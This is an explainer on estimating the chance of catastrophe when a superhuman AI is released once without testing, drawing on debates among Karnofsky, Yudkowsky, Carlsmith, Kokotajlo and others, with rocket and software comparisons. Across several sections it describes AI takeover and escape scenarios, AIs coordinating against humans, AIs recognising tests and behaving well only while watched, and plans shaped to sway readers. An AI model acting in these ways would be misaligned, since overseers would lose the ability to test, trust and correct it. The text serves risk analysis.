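# Estimating the probability of catastrophe for a one-shot AI release without prior testing

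## What is a one-shot release, and what does its probability of catastrophe measure?

A one-shot release is a single activation of a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) that nobody can undo, or repeat if it goes wrong. In most engineering, a team builds something, watches it fail, repairs it and tries again. But if an AI were powerful enough to keep people from switching it off, a serious fault on its first run might leave nobody able to repair it. Since the early 2010s, people who study the risks of AI have argued over how likely such a release would be to end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Their answers depend heavily on their assumptions about the AI, its builders and the checks made before it is activated.

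### Karnofsky's scenario

Holden Karnofsky made an early estimate in 2012, when he was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. People kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute (SI), a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. SI's main hope was Friendly AI, then the term for a superhuman AI whose builders give it goals that are good for humanity.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky grants SI nearly every favorable assumption. In his scenario, SI has built an AI vastly more intelligent than humans and has a formal argument that the AI's utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes, is Friendly. SI believes the argument is airtight, and 100 exceptionally able people with relevant experience have checked it. SI then activates the AI and lets it reshape the world as it sees fit.

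Karnofsky put the probability of an unfavorable outcome above 90%. By "unfavorable" he meant essentially equivalent to the result of an unfriendly AI, which, in his summary of SI's views, would "essentially wipe out humanity (or worse)". An AI that merely did less good than its builders hoped would not count.

Even so, the definition can be read in more than one way. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a discussion thread about the scenario, one participant argued that an unfriendly AI would probably not kill everyone. Killing people would gain it little, and might badly hurt its interests if another powerful agent, such as an alien AI already hidden in the solar system, wanted humans alive. The participant still thought such a world could be a huge loss. The argument is very speculative, but it shows why the definition's wording matters. A forecaster who counts only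 extinction could give a much lower probability than one who also counts the loss of human control, even if both expect the same events.

Karnofsky conceded that he had no tight argument for his figure. His main reason was an intuition that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". A feedback loop here is a cycle of acting, observing the result and correcting the plan. For example, a software company can release a program with many errors because users will report them and the company will fix them in later versions. In the scenario, SI has only its own prediction of what the AI will do. It gets its first real evidence about that prediction after the AI has begun to change the world, when it may be too late to make corrections.

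Most plans that fail do limited damage, as when a badly planned building runs late or leaks, so the intuition about plans doesn't by itself imply a catastrophe. Karnofsky therefore added a premise from SI, that even a small error in the AI's goals or its picture of the world would likely be catastrophic. He named several places where such an error could go unnoticed, and used an example from Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, who had pointed to the history of mistaken security proofs in cryptography. Someone who thinks most errors in an AI would be survivable has no reason to accept the 90%, even if they agree that untested plans usually contain errors.

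### What kind of number this is

The 90% is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. It cannot be a measured frequency, because nobody has released many superhuman AIs and counted the catastrophes. A credence of 90% in catastrophe means that the person thinks catastrophe is nine times as likely as its absence. Karnofsky wrote "exceeds", so his figure is a lower bound. Both 91% and 99.9% exceed it, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 9% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, a ninetyfold difference.

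Forecasters often distinguish two ways of arriving at a credence. Taking the outside view means using the failure rate of a reference class, a set of similar past cases, as the estimate for the new case. Taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the new case, such as how the AI represents its goals or which parts of the safety argument the reviewers could actually check. Karnofsky takes the outside view in his remark about complex plans, where the reference class is plans that people carried out without feedback. He takes the inside view when he looks for places where an error could go unnoticed.

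He did not count the plans in his class, though, and "usually" is weak support for a number as high as 90%, since it would still be correct if 60 out of 100 such plans failed. The choice of class is also open to dispute. Someone would expect surprises on nearly every first run if the class were all newly written computer programs, but far fewer if it were spacecraft software, which engineers write and check knowing that lives depend on it. Critics also asked how anybody could know in advance that a hundred able reviewers would miss a fatal flaw.

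### One press of the button

Nick Beckstead, who took part in the online discussion that followed, thought 90% was too high on any evidence he knew of. He said it would be more plausible if there were only one chance to push the "Big Red Button", if nobody could test the components beforehand or use boxing, and if most experts had not agreed that the AI was safe. He took the relevant case to be one with more of these precautions, and there 90% again seemed too high to him.

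A component test checks one part of a system before its builders join the parts and run them together. For example, they might check the part of an AI that predicts the consequences of actions before connecting it to the part that carries actions out. Boxing means running the AI in confinement, so that it cannot affect the outside world while people study it. Beckstead's strict case also covers a situation in which both methods are available but the forecaster is confident that neither will ever work. This is reasonable for the estimate, because a box that the AI can certainly escape is no more useful than no box, and the builders learn nothing from a test that a dangerous component would always pass.

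Beckstead called the 90% figure "more plausible" for the strict case than in general, but he did not endorse it even there.

The strict case also differs from the scenario Beckstead was answering. Karnofsky's scenario includes expert review by a hundred people who have checked the argument, while Beckstead's strict case leaves out expert agreement. If those checks count as endorsements, Karnofsky's release had one more safeguard than Beckstead's. Karnofsky still gave it a very high figure, which Beckstead found more plausible for the strict case.

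Beckstead noticed that the size of this gap depends on what the reviewers report. They might say they are highly confident that the AI is safe, or only that they tried hard to find an error and could not. He found Karnofsky's 90% very implausible if the reviewers vouch for the AI. If they have merely failed to find a flaw, he still did not believe the figure, but he did not think it obviously wrong. With this weaker report, the two cases are nearly the same, because all hundred reviewers could find no error and still decline to call the AI safe. The apparent disagreement about danger is therefore partly about what "checked" means.

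### The figure as a conditional probability

Both men were estimating a conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the supposition that certain other things hold. It can be written as

P(catastrophe | activation, conditions)

where the vertical bar reads "given". The exact definition is a ratio:

P(catastrophe | activation, conditions) = P(catastrophe and activation and conditions) / P(activation and conditions)

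In words: take all the ways the future might go, weighted by how likely each one is. Keep only those in which somebody activates an AI under the stated conditions. The conditional probability is the share of the remaining weight that ends in catastrophe. How much weight the first step threw away makes no difference to the answer. (The ratio does need the activation to have some chance of happening, however small.)

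What the probability means depends mostly on its conditions. At least five matter: how powerful the AI is, how carefully its builders designed it, what they tested, who reviewed it, and whether anyone can stop it after release. The table lists these conditions for each of the cases above. Beckstead said nothing new about power or design, so for those two the table uses the scenario he was replying to.

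| Condition | Karnofsky's scenario | Beckstead's strict case | Beckstead's case with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the AI | Vastly above human intelligence, able to reshape the world | Same | Same |
| Care in design | Best effort, with a formal argument that the team believes airtight | Same | Same |
| Tests beforehand | No experiment to test the theory | No component tests or boxing, or none that could work | Component tests and boxing |
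| Review | 100 able people check the argument | Most experts do not agree that the AI is safe | Most experts agree that it is safe |
| Chance to stop it | None | One press of the button | More than one chance |
| Probability of catastrophe | Above 90% | 90% is "more plausible" | 90% is too high |

The entry "None" for stopping the AI comes from Karnofsky's summary of SI's views, on which humans would be unable to prevent a superhuman AI from pursuing its goals. A year earlier, he had discussed this inability with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported SI. The transcript they edited together, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), deals at length with a "hard takeoff", the overnight development of a super-powerful, super-intelligent machine. Tallinn considered every form of hard takeoff dangerous because people can neither correct nor reverse it. This irreversibility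 makes a release one-shot. Releasing a very powerful AI with the same flaws would not be one-shot if people could reliably switch it off.

When a question doesn't specify the conditions of a release, a person's answer is an average over the conditions they have in mind, weighted by how likely they think each is. Suppose that Anna and Ben both put the chance of catastrophe at 90% for a release without precautions and 30% for a release with all of them. Anna thinks the two kinds are equally likely, so her answer for an unspecified release should be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. Ben thinks that only one release in ten would go ahead without precautions, so his should be 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%. Their answers differ by 24 points even though they agree on how dangerous each kind of release is.

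The decision to activate an untested AI is also evidence about the people who make it. Karnofsky considered a programmer who unleashes an AI to gain power ahead of rivals. Such a person would be ignoring the ordinary view that one should be very sure of a computer before letting it act in the world, and Karnofsky saw no reason to expect him to bother with Friendliness theory either. So unless the care taken in design is fixed as a condition, learning that someone has activated an untested AI should lower one's opinion of the design. Karnofsky avoids this problem in his own scenario by stipulating a team that has done its best.

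### The chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe

A conditional probability of 90% does not mean a 90% chance that AI will destroy humanity. The overall chance also depends on whether anyone makes a release of this kind, and on what happens if nobody does. Let R stand for a one-shot release under the stated conditions. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(R) × P(catastrophe | R) + P(no R) × P(catastrophe | no R)

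The last term covers every other route to catastrophe, such as AI systems that take control gradually, or a release under different conditions. Suppose that term is zero and P(catastrophe | R) is 90%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 4.5% if the chance of R is 5%, and 45% if the chance of R is 50%.

In his conversation with Karnofsky, Tallinn gave an overall estimate, putting the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster in double digits" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). On the simplified sum above, if Karnofsky's 90% is right, a probability of only about 11% for R is enough to bring the total to 10%, the lowest double-digit figure. Someone who thinks R is much less likely can accept Karnofsky's number and reject Tallinn's. An overall estimate also needs a deadline, unlike a conditional one, which already assumes that the moment of activation has come. Tallinn also put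 the chance of a hard takeoff in double digits, and for that estimate he specified this century.

Karnofsky had his own reasons to keep the two quantities apart. In the 2012 post he argued that the default picture of advanced AI should be a "tool" that works out options and displays them for a person to consider, as Google Maps displays a route without driving the car. If developers built tools of this kind, the release to which he gave a probability of catastrophe above 90% need never happen. His later warnings assumed different conditions. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* he referred to a "real and large risk" that AI systems would develop dangerous goals and defeat humanity, at least without specific efforts to prevent it, whereas the 2012 figure supposed that the best people available had made such efforts.

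Some replies to the 2012 post overlooked this difference. One participant in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* answered that Friendliness is hard, but that not trying is worse because an unfriendly AI is then almost certain. The participant was comparing two conditional probabilities, which does not rebut the 90% estimate. If careless design brought catastrophe 99% of the time and careful design 90%, care would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1% to 10%. That is a large gain, but the project would still probably fail.

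Another participant asked who had ever proposed to skip the tests. This person wrote that testing intelligent machines may have its risks, "but you can't not test!" This objection concerns the probability of R. If no sensible developer would activate such an AI untested, P(R) is small and Karnofsky's scenario contributes little to the overall danger, but the estimate of what would follow from an untested activation does not change.

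## Would anyone face a single try with no rehearsal?

The participant who protested in 2012 that "you can't not test!" was objecting to a scenario in which nobody could recover from a failure and the builders could learn nothing useful beforehand. Beckstead's strict case needs both assumptions to be true. Either can be true without the other, though people often treat them as one when they say "we only get one try". A skydiver whose parachute fails cannot repeat the jump, but the skydiver has trained on the ground, and the manufacturer has dropped the same model many times with a dummy. A cook trying an unfamiliar ingredient may have no idea how the dish will taste, but can throw it away and start again.

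### Failures that nobody can retrieve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of SI, gave the best-known version of the first claim in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argues in point 3 that people have to align a dangerously powerful AI, meaning give it goals that are safe for them, on the "first critical try". They can learn many things from weaker systems, whose faults will not kill them. But once an AI is able to kill everyone, a serious fault in it would leave no one alive to correct it and try again.

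Yudkowsky returned to the point in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and argued from three historical cases. One was NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had expected faults that no technician could reach, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive signals, so the engineers could not correct the mistake. An AI developer who plans to repair a system after release depends on a similar channel, such as an off switch or the ability to retrain the AI, and a fault in that channel would likewise leave the developer unable to make repairs.

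NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992 at a cost of $813 million and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. According to Yudkowsky, the best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked through a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and could test the probe in a vacuum chamber, but no chamber on Earth can reproduce months of weightlessness. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it.

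His last case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to stop another German invasion. The planners left a gap at the forested Ardennes because they thought an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give French troops time to arrive. In May 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes, and France fell. France had fought Germany before and could survive losing individual battles, but it could not go back to 1929 and extend the line. Yudkowsky uses this to answer people who say that AI developers will get many tries because most of their errors will be small, since a project can survive many small errors and still be ended permanently by a large one.

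One commenter on the essay redescribed the cases in terms of control theory, the study of how to keep a system on course by measuring and correcting it. The Viking engineers lost their only way of making corrections. With the Mars Observer, no sensor showed the engineers that anything needed correcting. France misjudged how fast the Germans would advance and how fast its own army could respond. Karnofsky worried about the absence of a feedback loop, but in all three cases somebody had planned for feedback and the loop failed.

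More tries can greatly raise the chance of at least one success, even if nobody learns anything between them. If each try independently has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one of five works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

Still, the finality of a failure doesn't make the failure likely. Yudkowsky picked cases that went wrong, so they show how such projects fail but not how often. Another commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one try at invading France, and succeeded. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, gives the example of sipping from a bottle of water. If the water contains a deadly poison, the drinker won't learn from the mistake, but people drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. He also notes that people sometimes get complex technical things right the first time, as with the moon landing. They usually do it by practicing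 where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough to the real ones that the lessons carry over. Whether AI developers can practice this way is a separate question from whether they could recover from a failure.

### How much earlier trials can teach

Yudkowsky grants that earlier trials teach something, and that the Mars Observer might have failed sooner if NASA had had less experience with probes. But he claims that NASA had not learned enough, and that AI developers will not learn enough either.

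Yudkowsky's main reason is that any experiment people can be sure of surviving has to use an AI too weak to kill them. The experimenters must then extrapolate to an AI that is strong enough to do so. He compares this to lending a man ten dollars to find out whether to trust him with a billion. The man may repay the ten dollars because he can see that it isn't worth stealing, so the repayment is little evidence of what he would do with the billion. Yudkowsky also thinks the step from safe experiments to a superintelligence must be far larger than the step from a NASA test chamber to space, because people understand how AI works much less well than NASA understood conditions in space.

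Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who directs the AI Futures Project, developed the comparison with spaceflight in a comment on the essay. Engineers can test a rocket with a dummy that weighs as much as an astronaut, because the rocket behaves the same way with either. But suppose the capsule's software had a variable that was 1 in every test and 0 only when live astronauts were aboard, much of the program depended on this variable, and nobody could read the code. Successful tests would then be poor evidence about the real flight. Tests of a capable AI might have the same problem, because the AI could work out whether it was being tested and behave accordingly. Kokotajlo added that an AI with no plan to deceive anyone could still change after release, when it meets ideas and arguments it never met in testing.

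Several researchers had already replied to the 2022 list. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky often moves from "you must get alignment right on the first critical try" to "you can't learn anything about alignment before it". Christiano expected to learn a lot from trial and error. Sam Marks, another researcher, gave a reason to expect this. AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, so developers could catch the early attempts and change their methods. Carlsmith likewise thinks developers might learn from catching AIs that attempt to take over.

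A commenter on the 2026 essay called these replies misreadings of Yudkowsky, which started a long argument. One participant defended Yudkowsky with a story about two painters. Alice asks whether they will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, and Bob answers that she is downplaying the importance of revenue. This doesn't answer her question, because she already knows that revenue pays the rent and is asking whether there will be enough of it. Another participant reread the 2022 list and judged that Marks had summarized it accurately. In the list, Yudkowsky accepts that people can gather information from weaker AIs, but he is extremely negative about how much this would help them with a lethal one.

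A participant whom the others call Ryan thought the two sides mostly disagree about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will still apply at the first critical try. Both accept that there is such a try and that people can learn something before it. In his view, the essay contains no argument that could establish how much will still apply. Marks agreed and restated his position as a claim about forecasting. He said that each level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that a forecaster who ignores the preparation people can do with weaker AIs will get a substantially worse estimate. The value of that preparation depends on how long they have with the weaker AIs, how well they use the time, and how similar those AIs are to the stronger ones.

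Ryan seems right about the essay. The Mars Observer is good evidence that careful people with good theories can learn too little from their tests, but it cannot show how much AI developers will learn from theirs. Yudkowsky and his critics may also disagree about both how closely the last survivable test will resemble the critical try and how close a resemblance is needed for success. One commenter read Yudkowsky as believing that a single relevant difference would probably be fatal. Someone who believes this will expect failure even after tests that look realistic in nearly every respect.

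Some evidence on the first quantity may already exist. A commenter drawing on forecasting research argued that almost nothing is wholly unique, and that anyone who predicts a sharp break with past experience should have to argue for it. The commenter wanted to know whether safety staff at the leading AI companies find that lessons from one model carry over to the next. If they do, forecasters should lower their estimate of the danger somewhat. But every model the staff have compared so far has been too weak to take over, so the comparison leaves out the step that worries Yudkowsky most.

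A more optimistic argument is that developers can do most of the work on paper. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, a LessWrong post, argues that the first critical try need not be the first attempt at a method of alignment. Engineers with good enough blueprints don't build the same bridge a hundred times to make sure it is safe. Limits on a weak system can also hold for a stronger one. AlphaGo, an AI that plays the board game Go, became better than the best humans and still never played anything else. One reply was that this does not apply to an AI that its developers intend to be general. Another appealed to the argument that AIs are "grown, not made". Engineers can calculate the load on a bridge because they chose its parts and know what each does, whereas AI developers choose a training process and have no comparable blueprint of the system it produces.

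### Does a first critical try have to happen?

Carlsmith asks whether a first critical try must come at all, which most of this debate takes for granted. In his account, it would be the first point at which AIs have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, meaning enough power to defeat or disempower everyone else. Until then, people are safe from a takeover even if the AIs want one, because an attempt would fail. From then on, people's safety depends on the AIs not choosing to try. He distinguishes four forms the advantage could take.

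In the simplest case, a single AI could take over without help from any other AI, which Carlsmith calls a unilateral advantage. If any AI ever has one, there is a first critical try in the ordinary sense, though its builders might not know it at the time. Carlsmith thinks people can and should try to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one AI. That would be hard if an AI could multiply its power very quickly by copying or improving itself.

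People might need other AIs to help them resist a takeover. For example, it might take a superintelligent AI to defend a network against a superintelligent hacker, or to check the work of an assistant whose reasoning no human can follow. The more people rely on such guards, the more power AIs collectively hold. Carlsmith says a group of AIs has a "coordination advantage" if its members could agree to act together and would win if they did. He expects some group to have this advantage eventually if development continues unabated, but he does not think this is certain. People might prevent it by denying the AIs any private channel for making an agreement, or by using simpler software with no goals of its own for some of the guarding. Even if a group had the advantage, it could take over only if every AI whose help was needed joined in.

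Takeover could also happen without any agreement among AIs. Suppose one AI escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country, and a few days later an unrelated AI does the same in another. If enough AIs sought power within a short period, people might be unable to contain them all, even if the AIs were fighting each other. Carlsmith calls this a short-term correlation advantage, and blocking communication between AIs wouldn't remove it. It seems unlikely that many AIs would act at exactly the same moment by chance, but a war or a natural disaster could give them all an opportunity at once, and one visible rebellion could prompt others.

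The AIs have a long-term correlation advantage if their escapes could be months apart and still combine to defeat people. This would be worse for people than a short-term correlation advantage, since the escapes wouldn't have to happen so close together. But Carlsmith thinks the long-term version is easier to avoid. If six months pass between two escapes, people have time to deal with the first AI before the second one acts.

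Only the unilateral form closely resembles pressing a button. In the other three, humanity could pass the critical point without any remarkable release that day, because one more company has handed its security to AI agents that thousands of other companies already use. These routes belong in the "no R" term of the formula for the overall chance of catastrophe.

There might also be more than one critical try. Kokotajlo expects several, because he imagines each generation of AI helping to build the next, with a new chance of misalignment each time. He would put developers' chance of success at about two thirds if they faced only one such try and had the usual amount of optimism. With two independent tries at those odds, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%.

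### Would a developer skip the tests?

Taken literally, the 2012 objection is strong, because it is hard to imagine a company switching on a very powerful AI without having tried any part of it. Developers also have commercial reasons to test. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* argues that companies would rather fully control a very powerful AI than have an AI that can mimic humans, and that a company that understands its technology will outperform one that only scales it up. One reply argued that more power will sell only if customers can control it.

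These incentives work best for faults that customers would notice. If an AI misunderstands instructions, its developer loses business and will look for the cause. But an AI that behaves well while it is too weak to take over would look like a good product, and its developer would have no particular commercial reason to distrust it. The strict case also includes releases whose tests could not work, so a sane developer could face it in several ways.

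A company might face a single try because it is racing competitors. In his comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Kokotajlo asks how long a company on the brink of rapid AI progress would pause for more testing and retraining. He thinks a year is out of the question, because competitors would overtake it, and a month is possible but unwelcome. In several war games at the AI Futures Project, the AIs told the people playing company chiefs that they could not reliably align the next generation without more time, and the chiefs overruled them for fear of falling behind. Real companies have the same incentive, but the games are weak evidence of how they would act, because people already worried about races designed them and the project had not published the rules.

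Competition can also lead a company to ignore a test that reveals danger. One participant in the same discussion hoped that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI, would let developers catch a dangerous system in time, turning a critical failure into an ordinary one. Another answered that the company would carry on anyway, because otherwise OpenAI would catch up.

Chernobyl is a real case in which people knew of a danger and did not remove it. According to a commenter on the essay, at least two specialists had described in classified reports how a reactor of that type could explode under the conditions in which one later did. The authorities thought the technical fix was too expensive for such a risk, so they relied on manuals that forbade operators to let the reactor approach those conditions. However, the control system did not display a key value that the operators needed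 in order to comply. If this account is right, the designers were sane and had not skipped the analysis, but they had decided that acting on it cost too much.

A sudden jump in capability could have a similar effect without any recklessness. If one version of an AI is clearly too weak to take over and the next is easily strong enough, the developers' latest evidence comes from a system very unlike the one they are about to run. The likelihood of such a jump is unsettled. Christiano was known for expecting a gradual transition, or "slow takeoff", but a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* reported secondhand that he now gives it only a 40% chance by his own definition. A takeoff that isn't slow by that definition need not be overnight. Even gradual progress wouldn't guarantee useful tests. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay compared the problem to the fear that a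 nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. If the danger begins only at a certain yield, exploding a bomb a tenth as large, then one a fifth as large, doesn't make the full-sized explosion any safer. The smaller tests help only if they reveal something about the mechanism, such as how close the air came to igniting.

In the hardest case, the test is as dangerous as the release. To find out directly whether an AI would take over if it could, a developer would have to give it a real chance to do so. If the developer can reliably stop the experiment, the AI has no such chance, and it might be behaving well for that reason. A direct test therefore has to be one the developer cannot reliably stop, which makes it equivalent to a release. Tests have led to disaster before, as when the Chernobyl reactor exploded during a safety test of its backup cooling.

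A developer might hope to avoid the dilemma by asking the AI only for plans and reading them before anyone acts, as Karnofsky proposed with his "tool". Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that showing someone a plan sounds harmless in ordinary English, but that a precise description of the system is more alarming. The AI would have to model the user and the world, then choose its explanations by how they would change the user's beliefs. Reading the plans is then a less independent check than it seems, because the AI has chosen what to show based on how it expects the reader to react.

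The 2012 objection is therefore much weaker when a company releases an AI after tests that were too short, that the company ignored, or that could not have revealed the fault.

### Between the strict case and an ordinary release

Kokotajlo treats "first" as a matter of degree. A flight to the International Space Station in a capsule identical to ten that have gone and returned safely is barely a first try, even if the astronauts are new. Sending a rocket into orbit when no earlier one has left the atmosphere is very much a first try. AI releases also vary in how far people could recover from a failure. In the strict case, the release has no precedent and people could not recover from a failure at all.

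Actual releases are some way from that extreme. In Kokotajlo's unflattering description, developers do some basic testing of many possible improvements, combine them, test the combination at small scale, scale it up, and then deploy the model inside the company to see what it can do. These stages give developers several chances to notice a problem. But each new model differs from the last in many ways at once, and Kokotajlo points out that fairly minor changes in rocket design have caused major failures.

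Kokotajlo also describes how developers could move a future release further from the strict case. They could make it less of a first try by testing the AI at length in situations very like the real one, if they can keep it from recognizing the tests. They could also make it less critical by adding layers of monitoring and redundancy, so that a misaligned AI would fail to take over and people could correct the mistake. He puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if the companies keep racing as they now plan to. His overall estimate of catastrophe is lower because governments might agree on rules that give developers time to take these measures.

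## How often do first attempts at other hard technologies fail?

If a developer did have only one try, the record of other first attempts would be the most obvious evidence about how it might go. Karnofsky appealed loosely to that record in 2012, when he wrote that complex plans usually fail without feedback. Yudkowsky replied at length that year, and in the comments on his reply both sides used spaceflight as their example.

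### Predicting a failure without knowing its cause

Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky what he knew in advance that a hundred able reviewers would all miss, and couldn't see how anyone could justifiably claim such knowledge. He was also hopeful because he thought the hidden difficulties in giving an AI good goals must be finite, like the complexity of the human brain. If humanity had two hundred years to work on the problem and faced no penalty for guessing wrong, he would be fairly relaxed about the outcome. In a one-shot release, however, the penalty for a wrong guess is enormous, and reviewers can still miss some of the difficulties even if their number is finite.

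One commenter thought Yudkowsky had asked for the wrong thing. If Karnofsky knew what the reviewers would miss, he could email them and they would fix it. The danger comes from not knowing where the failure will occur. The commenter claimed to have only a vague idea of what an O-ring was, but would still give any spaceflight a chance of disaster well above zero. (An O-ring is a rubber seal. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after O-rings in a booster joint let hot gas escape.) The commenter argued that people fail at nearly everything significant the first time, even when they try very hard, that their plans are almost always too optimistic, and that friendly AI is probably harder than anything they have ever done.

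The commenter is right that you can forecast failures without knowing their cause. An insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones have bad wiring. But the insurer has records of past fires, and the O-ring example supports only a chance of failure well above zero, not one near 90%. It is also a poor example of a fault that experts miss. Engineers at the company that made the boosters knew that hot gas had been eroding the seals. The night before the launch, they argued that the weather was too cold to fly, but their managers overruled them.

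In reply to the commenter, Yudkowsky agreed that Friendly AI was hard, but asked how someone who hasn't solved a problem can know that it is harder than everything people have done before. We know that nine people in a basement can't build a copy of the Space Shuttle because we know how to build one and how much labor it takes. An unsolved problem may look just as intimidating but need far less work once somebody has the key insight. He then imagined a person who gave a 90% chance that the first crewed Shuttle launch would explode on the pad, even if the physicist Richard Feynman had inspected and approved it, because the Shuttle was big, new and different. That person would clearly have been wrong. Yudkowsky asked why a 90% forecast for AI would be any better if it also came from ignorance.

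One successful launch is evidence against a 90% forecast of disaster, but it can't refute the forecast, because things with a 10% chance do happen. A success is nine times as likely if the risk was 10% as it is if the risk was 90%, so someone who found the two estimates equally believable beforehand should favor the lower one by nine to one afterward. For the Shuttle, there is also a good deal of other evidence.

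### The Shuttle's first flight

NASA first launched the Shuttle into orbit in April 1981, with two astronauts aboard. It had never flown the system to orbit without a crew, but it had tested much of it in other ways. Pilots had glided a prototype down from the back of a Boeing 747, and engineers had fired the main engines and boosters on the ground and run the flight software in simulators. Two days before the launch, NASA called off an earlier attempt because the backup computer couldn't synchronize with the four main ones. When the Shuttle did fly, the boosters produced a much stronger pressure wave at ignition than engineers had predicted, but the crew returned safely.

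Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident and wrote an appendix on the Shuttle's reliability for its report. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

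Feynman also reported an outside-view estimate for the boosters, which a safety officer had based on earlier solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. These included the early flights of new designs, when builders find and fix their errors, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket. NASA officials objected that the Shuttle had to be much safer than those rockets because it carried people and they did not. Carrying people was a reason to want a low failure rate, but it was poor evidence that the Shuttle had one.

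In *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), Teri Hamlin and other NASA analysts applied a modern risk model to the Shuttle as it was in 1981. They put the risk on the first flight at roughly 1 in 10, ten thousand times the managers' estimate, and found little improvement before the Challenger accident. If each flight had carried a 10% risk, the chance of surviving the 24 flights before Challenger's last would have been 0.9²⁴, or about 8%, so their figure may be somewhat too high, though NASA may also have been lucky.

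The managers' estimate was far too optimistic, as the commenter said, but Yudkowsky was right that the 90% forecast was far too high, even by the most pessimistic of these estimates. We can't conclude much about an untested AI from either point, because NASA had spent years testing nearly everything it could without going to orbit.

### Maiden flights of new rockets

NASA had also been launching people into space for twenty years by 1981. Beginners do much worse. Of the eight US start-ups that flew their first orbital rockets between 2006 and January 2025, seven failed to reach orbit on the maiden flight: SpaceX (Falcon 1), Rocket Lab (Electron), Virgin Orbit (LauncherOne), Astra (Rocket 3), Firefly (Alpha), ABL (RS1) and Relativity (Terran 1). The exception was Blue Origin's New Glenn, whose maker had already flown a smaller rocket to the edge of space many times.

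Of seven rockets from established American builders, one failed on its first flight, compared with seven of the eight in the previous group. Delta III failed in 1998, but Atlas III, Atlas V, Delta IV, Antares, the Space Launch System and Vulcan all reached orbit at the first attempt between 2000 and 2024. Their builders had experienced staff, and most of the rockets used engines or other major parts from earlier ones. Both counts are small and the seven rockets are only a sample, so they give a rough idea of the failure rates at best. Still, the two records are very different for what sounds like the same task.

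The beginners had fired their engines on test stands, filled and pressurized their tanks and simulated the flight. But ground tests can miss faults that appear only when the parts fly together, and sometimes builders don't run the test that would have caught the fault. In 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds after liftoff. Its engineers had reused guidance software that worked well on Ariane 4, without running it through a simulated Ariane 5 flight. The new rocket gained sideways speed faster, which produced a number too large for the space reserved for it in the software, and the guidance system shut down.

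Most start-ups also expect a second try. SpaceX lost three Falcon 1 rockets before the fourth reached orbit in 2008. Such a company may sensibly launch early and accept a high chance of failure, because it will learn more from the flight than from another year on the ground. The failure rate of seven in eight therefore reflects the builders' willingness to fail as well as the difficulty of rocketry. An AI developer who knew that failure would be final would presumably wait longer and test more, except in the strict case, where testing is no use.

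### Software on its first run

In another part of the 2012 discussion, a commenter asked what share of complex programs do something on their first run that their programmers hadn't anticipated. The commenter guessed close to 100%, and thought 90% was quite generous for Karnofsky's scenario. Someone replied that this was true of ordinary programs, where errors don't matter much, but that a better comparison would be code that people check carefully because lives depend on it.

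The usual example of reliable software is the Shuttle's flight software. Charles Fishman's magazine article *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996) reports that the three latest versions at the time, each 420,000 lines long, had one error each, and the latest eleven had 17 in total. Feynman, who criticized much else at NASA, thought the software checking was of the highest quality.

One error in 420,000 lines is very good, but 17 errors in eleven versions is still an average of about 1.5 per version. If errors were spread randomly among versions at that rate, the chance that a given version contained at least one would be 1 − e^(−17/11), or about 79%. So even with such careful checking, a new version of the program would probably contain a mistake. But no software mistake destroyed a Shuttle. NASA lost two in 135 flights, Challenger and Columbia, both to other causes.

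Participants disagreed about how far this bears on AI. One pointed out that NASA could run its code thoroughly in simulation, which is like having a way of boxing an AI that is known to be perfect. Yudkowsky noted that NASA's code can't check itself and that no AI had reviewed it. The first participant answered that software tested in ordinary simulation still works much better on its first real run than software that has never been run. The person who had quoted Fishman's figures added that those figures came after many years of debugging in practice, and that even one error in the wrong place would be very bad.

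Another participant suspected that people meant different things by running a program "for the first time". A program that has spent years in a simulator is running for the first time only in a narrow sense. Fishman's versions weren't first attempts even in that sense, since each revised a program that had already flown.

### An estimate from no trials at all

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a simple rule for turning a record into a probability for the next case:

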